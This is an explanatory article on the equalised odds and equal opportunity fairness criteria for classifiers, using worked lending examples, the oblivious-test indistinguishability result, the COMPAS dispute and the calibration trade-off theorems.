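# Equal opportunity and equalised odds: defining, measuring and enforcing equal error rates in classification

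## Classifiers, their errors and earlier tests for discrimination

Equalised odds and equal opportunity are two statistical tests for discrimination in automated decisions. Both compare how a decision rule treats people from different groups who have the same outcome. In lending, equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay get loans at the same rate in each group. Equalised odds also requires this for applicants who would default. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced both tests in their 2016 paper *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

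Machine learning was by then shaping decisions about credit, jobs, education and criminal justice, all fields where the law restricts discrimination. A White House report that year had called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. Practitioners already had two ways to try to prevent discrimination, but neither was good enough. They could withhold the protected attribute (the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups) from the algorithm, or they could require the same approval rate in every group, a condition known as demographic parity.

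### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a rule that predicts which category a case belongs to from facts about it, called features. A lender's classifier, for example, uses an applicant's income, payment history and existing debts to predict whether that person will repay a loan. The true outcome, or label, is written Y and equals 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The prediction, Ŷ, is also 1 or 0, and the lender approves the loan when Ŷ = 1. The rule usually comes from supervised learning, in which an algorithm uses data on past borrowers with known outcomes to find a rule that predicts those outcomes well.

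A classifier normally combines the features into a score, a single number that rises with the likelihood of repayment, and bases its guess on that score. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification* that the ideal score is the share of people with the same features who have the positive outcome. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

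The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. In an online demonstration by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. Lending to someone with probability p of repaying therefore earns the bank 300p − 700(1 − p) dollars on average, which is above zero only when p is above 0.7.

Take ten applicants with scores of 92, 85, 78, 71, 66, 58, 49, 43, 35 and 20. Suppose that the ones scoring 92, 85, 71, 66 and 43 would repay a loan and the other five would default. (A real lender never finds out what the people it turned away would have done, which causes trouble for anyone trying to measure these things.) With a threshold of 60, the decisions and the true outcomes fall into a two-by-two table:

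| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 4 true positives | 1 false positive |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 1 false negative | 4 true negatives |

The table gives three rates. The base rate is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive, here five in ten, or 50%. It depends only on the applicants, not on the classifier. The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), here four in five, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), here one in five, or 20%. The true and false positive rates each use a single column of the table, so if twenty more defaulters applied, the base rate would fall to about 17% but the true positive rate would stay at 80%.

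Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention, and it often causes confusion. Here the positive outcome is repayment, the outcome that merits the loan. Analysts who predict default often label default as positive, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

A threshold of 60 is only one choice. Lowering the threshold step by step, and using the $300 and $700 from the demonstration, gives:

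| Threshold | Approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 5 | $0 |
| 80 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 7 | $600 |
| 60 | 5 | 80% | 20% | 8 | $500 |
| 40 | 8 | 100% | 60% | 7 | −$600 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 5 | −$2,000 |

The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing) plots these pairs of rates, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the lender refuses everyone, and ends in the top right, where the lender approves everyone. The curve steps up each time the threshold drops past a repayer's score and right each time it drops past a defaulter's. A perfect score would give a curve that runs straight up to the top left corner and then across, while a score unrelated to repayment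 would give roughly a diagonal line from bottom left to top right.

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. This list has 25 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, and the repayer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the area is 0.8. Changing the threshold only moves the lender along the curve, and raising the curve requires a better score. The most profitable threshold in the table is not the most accurate one. When there are two groups of applicants, each has its own curve, so one threshold can give the two groups quite different error rates.

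### Ignoring the protected attribute

The simplest safeguard is to leave the protected attribute out of the data, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness". In America, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics, and Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that lending algorithms exclude race and gender in order to comply. One advantage over human judgement is that a lender can guarantee that race was not among an algorithm's inputs, as Gillis and Spiess (2019) point out in *Big Data and Discrimination*. Nobody can prove that a mortgage broker who met an applicant face to face ignored the applicant's race.

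Even when a classifier isn't given a protected attribute such as race, other features carry the same information. Hardt and his co-authors call these features redundant encodings, while lenders and lawyers usually call them proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or are people of colour, can be carried out using only applicants' addresses.

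Many weakly predictive features can together act as a proxy. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to the site Pinterest was only slightly correlated with being female, but visits to many such sites can together identify gender fairly well. Suppose two equally large groups differ on each feature by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the features are independent and normally distributed. Guessing someone's group from one feature is then right 54% of the time. With 100 features it is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right 98% of the time. If group membership helps to predict repayment, a learning algorithm with that many features can end up with essentially the same classifier whether or not the data include group membership.

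Lenders can remove the proxies as well, and Sharma reports that some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables for this purpose. But proxies often help to predict repayment, so removing them lowers accuracy, and it may not achieve much. Gillis and Spiess tested this in a simulation built on mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990. They trained an algorithm on 2,000 clients with about fifty variables each and then predicted default for 2,000 new ones. When they dropped race, much of the difference in predicted default between white, black and Hispanic applicants remained. When they also dropped the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

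To get that result, Gillis and Spiess had to simulate the defaults, and in their model race has no direct effect on default, so the remaining gap reflects differences in the applicants' other attributes. The result is good evidence that removing inputs does not equalise predictions, but poor evidence that the algorithm was inferring race. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) provide better data on that question in *Predictably Unequal*, which used US mortgage records to separate two effects of better prediction: a more flexible model can find real patterns that a simpler one misses, or it can "triangulate" a characteristic that the lender left out. In a column for VoxEU they reported that flexibility, the first of these, was the main source of the unequal effects. The importance of proxies therefore varies from case to case, but the case against unawareness still holds because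 it never depended on proxies alone.

Ignoring the protected attribute can do harm even when no other feature encodes it, because the same evidence can support different conclusions in different groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's most talented go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for economics graduates in both groups will pick the wrong members of the minority. Credit scores may have a similar flaw. Gillis and Spiess suggest that if minority borrowers more often use lenders outside the mainstream, and rating agencies treat that kind of credit less favourably, a lender should give the score less weight for those borrowers, which it can do only if it knows who they are.

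The case study in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. It sets a single cut-off for everyone at 620, a common threshold for prime-rate loans. Under this race-blind rule, Black people who would not default were much less likely to clear the cut-off than white or Asian people who would not default. The rule was therefore a weak safeguard, since it left this gap among creditworthy people and kept 99.3% of the profit available to a lender free to set a different threshold for each race.

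### Demographic parity

Demographic parity restricts a classifier's decisions rather than its inputs. It requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b, where A is the protected attribute. If the lender approves 60% of one group, it must approve 60% of the other. A looser version might require only that the lower approval rate be at least 80% of the higher one.

A lender cannot evade the condition by using proxies, because it applies to the decisions however the lender reached them. Checking it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, so there is no need to wait to see who repays. It also expresses the moral view that all groups have an equal claim to the good in question. But Dwork and colleagues argued in 2011 that it was an inadequate definition of fairness, and Hardt, Price and Srebro built on their criticism.

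One defect of demographic parity appears when base rates differ. Suppose eight of ten applicants in group a would repay and five of ten in group b. A lender with perfect foresight would approve those thirteen, but demographic parity forbids this because the approval rates, 80% and 50%, differ. To comply, the lender must knowingly make at least three errors. If it approves five in each group, it refuses three people who would have repaid. If it approves eight in each, it lends to three who will default. Approving six or seven in each also produces three errors, and approving fewer than five or more than eight produces more. When the groups are equal in size, the share of wrong decisions under demographic parity is always at least half the difference in base rates, however good the classifier is.

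In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a blog post about the paper, Hardt (2016) argues that because heart failure is much more common in men than in women, nobody would want a diagnostic test that had to flag both at the same rate. In the credit data, demographic parity left the lender with 69.8% of the maximum profit.

Lost profit is the weaker part of this objection, since a fairness rule may well be worth paying for. The stronger part is that a decision which matches what each person really goes on to do "can hardly be considered discriminatory", as Hardt and colleagues put it. Someone who thinks the difference in base rates results from past injustice may not accept that, and would still see some appeal in demographic parity. The disagreement is then about whether the true outcome is a legitimate reason to treat people differently.

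The other defect of demographic parity is harder to defend on any view. The criterion constrains how many people in each group the lender approves, but not which ones. Suppose each group has ten applicants, five of whom would repay. A lender that approves the five repayers in group a and the five defaulters in group b satisfies demographic parity, because it approves half of each group. Its true positive rate is 100% in group a and 0% in group b.

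Dwork and colleagues describe how someone could do this out of malice, choosing unqualified members of a group so that their bad record can be used to justify turning the group away later. A milder version they mention occurs in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the strongest ones. Ignorance can have the same effect without any malice. A lender with years of data on group a and little on group b will choose carefully in group a and more or less at random in group b. Group b's borrowers then default more often, and those defaults go into the data for the next classifier.

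Less extreme forms of this occur with real scores. In a similar analysis of the 2003 credit data, *Classification* finds that equal approval rates give black applicants a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian applicants. Parity between groups also doesn't guarantee fair treatment of the people within them. An advertiser can show an offer to equal shares of two groups but choose people who are likely to want it in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other.

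### The missing outcome

Both defects of demographic parity arise because its definition does not include Y. The definition of fairness through unawareness also omits Y. In 2011, Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative that requires classifiers to treat similar people similarly, but applying it means first specifying how similar any two people are for the task. Hardt, Price and Srebro thought such a measure would often be hard to obtain.

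Hardt, Price and Srebro wanted a test that a perfect classifier would always pass, so the test had to use the true outcome. They also wanted it to work without anyone having to decide what a ZIP code or a surname stands for. They call a test of this kind "oblivious", because it depends only on the joint distribution of the decision, the true outcome and the group. The restriction also had a practical reason, since credit-scoring companies keep their formulas secret and an outsider often has only the scores to compare with outcomes and groups. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, such a test can use only eight numbers, which are the four cells of a two-by-two table of decisions against true outcomes for each group.

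## The two definitions and what they leave out of account

A classifier satisfies equalised odds when its prediction, Ŷ, is independent of the protected attribute, A, among people who have the same true outcome, Y (written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y). In lending, for example, if you already know whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's race doesn't help you guess whether the lender approved the loan. Race and approval can still be correlated across all applicants, but only because both are correlated with repayment.

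When the decision and the outcome are both yes or no, the definition comes down to two equations, which must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

- Equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)
- Equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Equal opportunity requires only that true positive rates be equal across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* treats Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. In lending, the definition places no condition on how the lender treats people who would default, so it usually costs the lender less than equalised odds.

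*Classification* calls equalised odds "separation", and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, list "disparate mistreatment" as another name for it. Equal false positive rates alone are often called "predictive equality".

### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 500 from group B, and makes these decisions:

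| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 | 80 | 120 | 30 |
| Refused | 120 | 320 | 80 | 270 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 30% |

The lender fails both tests. An applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 60% chance in group B. If the lender approved group B's repayers at group A's rate, it would approve 160 of them instead of 120. But it could also satisfy equal opportunity by cutting its approvals of group A's repayers from 480 to 360, which would benefit nobody in group B.

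The gap in false positive rates is harder to object to. Group B's defaulters get loans at half the rate of group A's, so matching group A would mean lending to 60 of them instead of 30, and nobody wants more bad loans for their own sake. The argument for including this gap is that the lender is more lenient towards bad risks in group A. The lender could also close the gap by approving 40 of group A's defaulters instead of 80, although a stricter threshold on the same score would also turn away some of group A's repayers.

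Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either test. The lender decides correctly in 800 of 1,000 cases in group A (80%) and 390 of 500 in group B (78%). An auditor who compared only those figures would find almost nothing wrong. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that a classifier can be equally accurate across groups and still make very different kinds of error in each.

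### Whose errors equal opportunity covers

Equal opportunity protects people whose true outcome is 1 from a prediction of 0, so the choice of which outcome to label 1 determines whom it protects. If an analyst labels default as 1, the true positive rate becomes the share of defaulters whom the lender correctly refuses, which is 80% in group A and 90% in group B. The lender still fails, but the gap is now 10 points between the two groups' defaulters instead of 20 points between their repayers. It could pass by approving 30 more defaulters in group B, while still refusing 40% of that group's repayers and only 20% of group A's. Swapping the labels doesn't affect equalised odds, which covers both kinds of error.

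Lecture notes for *CS 294*, a Berkeley course on fairness in machine learning, recommend equal opportunity when outcome 1 is desirable, or equivalently when false negatives cause most of the harm. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) puts hiring and university admissions in that category. It recommends equal false positive rates instead for firing and criminal risk assessment, where a positive prediction leads to bad treatment. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a guide to testing language models for bias, similarly distinguishes "assistive" from "punitive" decisions.

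Google's *Fairness*, a page of guidance for developers, notes that equal opportunity needs a clear-cut preferred label and suggests equalised odds where both outcomes matter equally. Some decisions fit neither category well. Lending is less clear-cut than it looks, because approval is not simply a benefit to a borrower who defaults and ends up with debts and a worse credit record.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also raises a more basic objection to comparing false positive rates, arguing that unequal rates are not in themselves a measure of unfairness. A group with a higher base rate tends to have a higher false positive rate too. In the criminal justice dispute that made the measure prominent, the group with the higher base rate was also the disadvantaged one, so equalising the rates seemed to help it. But if a positive decision benefits defendants, equalising the rates can mean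 setting a higher threshold for black defendants and helping fewer of them. True positive rates usually depend on base rates in the same way, so the objection also applies to equal opportunity.

### Scores, several groups and several outcomes

Both definitions so far concern final decisions. A score R satisfies equalised odds if R ⊥ A | Y, which means that the distribution of scores among repayers is the same in every group, and so is the distribution among defaulters. Any decision rule that uses only the score, such as a single threshold, then also satisfies equalised odds.

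On the ROC graph from the previous section, each group's pair of false and true positive rates is a point, (0.2, 0.8) for group A and (0.1, 0.6) for group B. Equal opportunity requires the two points to be at the same height, and equalised odds requires them to coincide. A score satisfies equalised odds only if the groups' points coincide at every threshold. Two groups can have the same curve without meeting this requirement, because group A might reach a given point at a score of 620 and group B at 580, and a single cut-off would then give them different error rates.

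With more than two groups, the definitions stay the same but there are more pairs to compare. When there are several protected attributes, an analyst can treat each combination, such as older black women, as a separate group. This matters because, as Grazioso and colleagues recount from earlier work, a classifier can pass for each attribute separately and fail badly for a combination of them. But the groups soon become too small to give reliable estimates of their error rates.

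Equalised odds still applies when there are more than two outcomes, but it imposes more constraints. If the lender predicts whether each borrower will pay on time, pay late or default, P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a) must be the same in every group for every true outcome j and prediction k. This gives six independent equations for each pair of groups, compared with two when there are only two outcomes.

Equal opportunity doesn't carry over so neatly to three outcomes. With two outcomes, a group's true positive rate fully describes how the classifier treats its repayers, because the classifier refuses every repayer it doesn't approve. With three, there is more than one way to be wrong. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 70% of on-time payers in both groups, but predicts that the other 30% will pay late if they belong to group A and default if they belong to group B. It then treats the groups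 differently, even though their on-time payers have the same chance of a correct prediction. Grazioso and colleagues call an equal chance of a correct prediction for each true outcome "diagonal equality", which other researchers have called multi-class equal opportunity. If instead every type of error has the same rate in both groups, full equalised odds follows, because the probabilities of the possible predictions for each true outcome add up to one.

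A common shortcut is to compare one outcome with all the others combined, and *Bring Your Own Prompts* recommends this for sensitive classes. Grazioso and colleagues tested the shortcut on census records sorted into three classes by income and education. When they kept the three classes separate, the largest difference between men and women in any of the rates was 0.33. Comparing only the low-income, low-education class with everyone else gave 0.09, and comparing only the high-income class gave 0.18. Only the comparison for the low-income, high-education class gave the full 0.33, and an auditor would not know in advance to pick that class. Across the study, the shortcut usually understated the gaps but sometimes exaggerated them.

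### Classifiers that always pass

A perfect classifier satisfies both definitions, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. In the lending example it would approve 600 people in group A and 200 in group B.

A useless classifier can satisfy both definitions. A lender that approves everyone has true and false positive rates of 100% in both groups, and one that refuses everyone has rates of 0%. A lottery that approves 30% of applicants at random has rates of 30%. Both definitions compare error rates between groups but don't limit how high those rates are, so a result on either means little unless accuracy or profit is reported with it.

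Better prediction makes the tests easier to pass. If no group has a false negative rate or a false positive rate above 5%, no gap between groups can be larger than 5 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* presents this alignment with accuracy as one of the main attractions of its definitions. But the alignment depends on accuracy in every group. A classifier that is very accurate for 95% of applicants and very inaccurate for a minority group making up the other 5% has good average accuracy but can still fail the tests by a wide margin.

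A perfect classifier satisfies both definitions, which is reassuring only if the outcome is worth predicting. Grazioso and colleagues call criteria of this kind "conservative" because a classifier that perfectly reproduces an unjust pattern of outcomes also satisfies them.

### When equalised odds also gives demographic parity

A group's approval rate depends on its base rate and its two error rates. If p is the base rate, then

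approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For group A this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and for group B it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, as in the table.

Now suppose that equalised odds holds, so that groups a and b share the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

difference in approval rates = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR).

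Demographic parity requires this to be zero, so one of the brackets must be zero. Either the base rates are equal, or TPR = FPR and repayers and defaulters are equally likely to get loans. Bargh and colleagues prove the result in this form, and *Classification* proves a version for scores.

If the lender gave group B the same error rates as group A, it would approve 160 repayers and 60 defaulters, or 44% of the group, against 56% of group A. The 12-point gap is the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.6, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Under equalised odds, better prediction would therefore move the lender further from demographic parity, and a perfect classifier would widen the gap to the full 20 points.

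Neither equalised odds nor demographic parity implies the other. The lender that approves 56% of one group and 44% of the other satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation for a widely used software toolkit, therefore wrongly describes equalised odds as "stricter than demographic parity".

Equal opportunity is easier to reconcile with demographic parity, because it does not require equal false positive rates. The lender could approve 480 repayers and 40 defaulters in group A, and 160 repayers and 100 defaulters in group B. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80% and an approval rate of 52%, but the false positive rate would be 10% in group A and 33% in group B.

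The distinction matters to auditors who have no data on outcomes and so can check only approval rates. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, point out that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a form of demographic parity for assessing risk profiling but does not explicitly mention error rates. Groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. Bargh and colleagues advise looking for differences in base rates before drawing conclusions either way.

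With three or more outcomes, a useful classifier can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity even when the groups differ. Suppose the same share of each group defaults, but group A has more people who repay early and group B more who repay on time. A classifier that spots likely defaulters but treats early and on-time payers alike can satisfy both. Grazioso and colleagues derive the general condition, that the differences between the groups must cancel out in the classifier's predictions, and expect it to be exceedingly rare in practice.

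### What an oblivious test can use

Both tests are oblivious, meaning that they use only the eight counts in the lender's table. Two lenders with the same eight counts get the same result, even if one studied payment histories and the other marked applicants down for their surnames.

A regulator or a journalist can therefore run the tests with three columns of data (prediction, outcome and group), without deciding whether a given feature is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* aims to avoid such judgements, on the grounds that they require subjective interpretation or assumptions about causes.

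But whether a lender has discriminated may depend on those things. According to *Classification*, acceptance rates might differ because a decision maker spitefully took group membership into account, or because an unequal society gave one group an advantage before anyone applied. Both are concerning, but the decision maker is directly responsible only for the first.

### Two stories behind the same numbers

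Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that this limitation applies to every oblivious test, including their own. They described two situations that seem very different in terms of fairness and showed that both could produce the same data. In a lending version of these situations, one involves ancestry and the other wealth.

In the ancestry story, group membership is correlated with repayment, and the lender has two features. One is a marker of the group, such as the languages spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession, which helps predict repayment only as a sign of the group. The other is the applicant's financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. A score based on financial activity alone satisfies equalised odds and seems fair. But the lender can predict better by adding the group marker, so the best score rates people partly on their ancestry. That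 score fails equalised odds, and most people would say it should.

In the wealth story, one group is richer than the other, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. The best score is the applicant's wealth alone, and adding group membership would not improve it. Yet this score also fails equalised odds, because even among people who would repay, members of the richer group tend to be richer. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender has to take group membership into account and demand more wealth from the richer group. The paper describes this as a form of "corrective discrimination".

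The proof uses a numerical version of each story. Half the applicants are in the group A = +1 and half are in the group A = −1, and Y is +1 for repayment and −1 for default.

- **Ancestry.** The log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting) are 2A, so about 88% of the +1 group repay and 12% of the −1 group. Financial activity, X, equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing X adds 2X to the log-odds, which makes them 2(A + X). The best score is therefore A + X.
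- **Wealth.** Within each group, wealth, W, has exactly the distribution that A + X has in the ancestry story. The log-odds of repayment are 2W, whichever group the applicant belongs to. The best score is therefore W.

Within each group, the best score has the same distribution in both stories, and in both an applicant with a score of r has log-odds of repayment of 2r. Those facts fix the joint distribution of group, score and outcome, so it is the same in both stories. The best score that satisfies equalised odds also matches, because in each story it is the best score minus A, which is X in the ancestry story and W − A in the wealth story.

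Two applicants, one from each group, can both have a best score of 1 and so an 88% chance of repaying. In the wealth story they are equally wealthy. In the ancestry story the applicant from the +1 group has a financial record of 0 and the one from the −1 group has a record of 2, and the lender treats them as equals only because of their ancestry.

If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, the rates are these in both stories:

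| | True positive rate, +1 group | True positive rate, −1 group | False positive rate, +1 group | False positive rate, −1 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 98% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Best score satisfying equalised odds | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |

An auditor with this table can tell that the best score falls far short of equalised odds, but not whether the lender is penalising people for their ancestry or lending according to wealth. A more sophisticated oblivious test would not help, because it would use the same data.

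Even seeing the features doesn't tell the auditor which causal story is true. If the auditor also has columns for the group marker, financial activity and wealth, and wealth always equals the sum of the other two, the data still fit both stories. To choose between them, the auditor has to know what the columns represent and which variables affect which.

*State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) restates the result using advertisements for software engineering jobs. Anyone who declares the best score fair must accept it even when it relies on a direct indicator of sex, but the alternative, a score that satisfies equalised odds, may use sex to make its correction, which the law may forbid.

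One pair of indistinguishable cases is enough to prove that no oblivious test can always separate profiling from the use of a legitimate predictor. The distributions here were contrived to make the two cases match. Real cases may be less ambiguous, because an investigator usually knows something about what the features mean.

The result helped to motivate research on causal definitions of fairness. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) cites it as showing that criteria based on observed data are too weak, and proposes a framework that treats a protected attribute separately from its proxies. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) suggests that people probably interpret equalised odds causally, to mean that group membership should affect the prediction only as far as the true outcome justifies. The definition itself requires only a pattern in the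 data, and in the wealth story the lender has to use group membership to produce that pattern.

Under the heading "Measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", Hardt, Price and Srebro wrote that passing their tests is not conclusive proof of fairness and that failing them is not proof of unfairness. They intended the tests to discover and measure possible problems, and thought that settling those problems would take substantial investigation of the particular field.

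In the lending example, the 20-point gap in true positive rates is a reason to investigate which features lower the scores of group B's repayers, what those features measure, and whether the lender has too little data on group B to recognise its good borrowers. The answers might lead to a discrimination case or to better data on group B, but the eight counts would be the same either way.

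## Choosing between equal error rates and calibrated scores

A dispute about American criminal courts turned unequal error rates into a public issue in 2016. Courts in several states give judges scores from risk-assessment programs. COMPAS, one of the most widely used, estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which faced new charges within two years. They concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

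COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts:

| | Black, reoffended | Black, did not reoffend | White, reoffended | White, did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
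| Medium or high score | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low score | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

Unlike in lending, a positive prediction here is bad for the person who receives it, so false positives are the errors that hurt defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. COMPAS therefore fell far short of equalised odds, and both gaps favoured white defendants.

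Northpointe replied that defendants with medium or high scores reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. ProPublica's own counts support this, since 63% of the black defendants with such scores reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants. Other researchers found that the rates were also similar across races at each individual score.

Critics also complained that ProPublica had set its cut-off too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found large gaps in error rates at a cut-off of 7 as well as at 4. A later re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that reoffenders made up 45.1% of ProPublica's data when the correct figure was 36.2%. This inflated the share of high scorers who reoffended, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same true outcome.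 Both sides accepted most of the figures but disagreed about which ones measured bias.

### What calibration requires

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share p of the people with a score of p have the positive outcome. For example, about 70 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay, in both group A and group B. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so researchers use a slightly weaker condition, which is that each score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group.

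Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration within each group matters to whoever uses the score. If a score of 0.7 meant a 75% chance of repayment in group A but 60% in group B, a lender that knew this would have a clear incentive to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group.

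Northpointe's own test concerned precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct (also called positive predictive value, or PPV). "Predictive parity" requires precision to be the same in every group. In the lending example, 480 of the 560 borrowers approved in group A repay (85.7%), compared with 120 of the 150 approved in group B (80%). A gap like this can arise even if the lender's score is perfectly calibrated. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.7, and approved applicants mostly score around 0.9 in group A but around 0.8 in group B, a larger share of those approved in group A will repay.

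Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the number of false positives, but they are shares of different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants, who made up 37% of the black defendants it flagged and 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend.

### Why unequal base rates force a choice

If the lender achieved equalised odds by approving 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B, as it does in group A, it would approve 160 repayers and 60 defaulters in group B, as in the previous section. Then 72.7% of approved borrowers in group B would repay, compared with 85.7% in group A. Closing the gaps in error rates would therefore widen the gap in precision from 6 percentage points to 13.

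The arithmetic works the same way for any pair of groups. If p is a group's base rate, approved repayers make up a share p × TPR of the group and approved defaulters a share (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an approved borrower repays:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

Under equalised odds, TPR / FPR is the same in both groups, so precision can be equal only if the base rates are. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds are 1.5 × 4, or 6 to 1, in group A, and 0.67 × 4, or about 2.7 to 1, in group B. Chouldechova writes the same identity as

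FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FNR is the false negative rate, and concludes that any tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates when base rates differ.

In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same precision and the same true positive rate for both races, those base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which its slightly higher precision for black defendants only partly offset. The base rates therefore made some gap inevitable at equal precision, but did not determine its size.

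The identity still allows equal error rates and equal precision when a lender approves no defaulters. If the lender also approves half the repayers in each group, its error rates are equal and its precision is 100% in both groups. But people refused in group A are more likely to be repayers than people refused in group B. The lender refuses 700 people in group A, of whom 300 (43%) would have repaid, and 400 in group B, of whom 100 (25%) would have repaid.

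Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem that covers the whole score, including the part that leads to refusals. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People with the positive outcome have the same average score in every group.
- People with the negative outcome have the same average score in every group.

These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Equalised odds for scores is stronger than the conditions on averages because it requires the whole distribution to match, so it also conflicts with calibration.

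The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people who repay. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, the same in both groups. With the lender's base rates of 60% and 40%, this gives:

- Group A: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6
- Group B: 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

Adding the equations gives y + x = 1, and subtracting them gives y − x = 1. So y is 1 and x is 0, which means every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

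A second theorem in the same paper shows that approximate fairness does not avoid the problem. A score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must be close to perfect, or the base rates must be close to equal. Suppose repayers in both groups have an average score of 0.9. Calibration then forces the defaulters' averages to be 0.15 in group A and 0.07 in group B, a gap some people might tolerate. If repayers average only 0.7, the defaulters' averages are 0.45 and 0.20. COMPAS is far from perfect. ProPublica found that it ranked the risks of two defendants correctly about 64% of the time.

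The theorem holds regardless of how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's estimates as well as an algorithm's.

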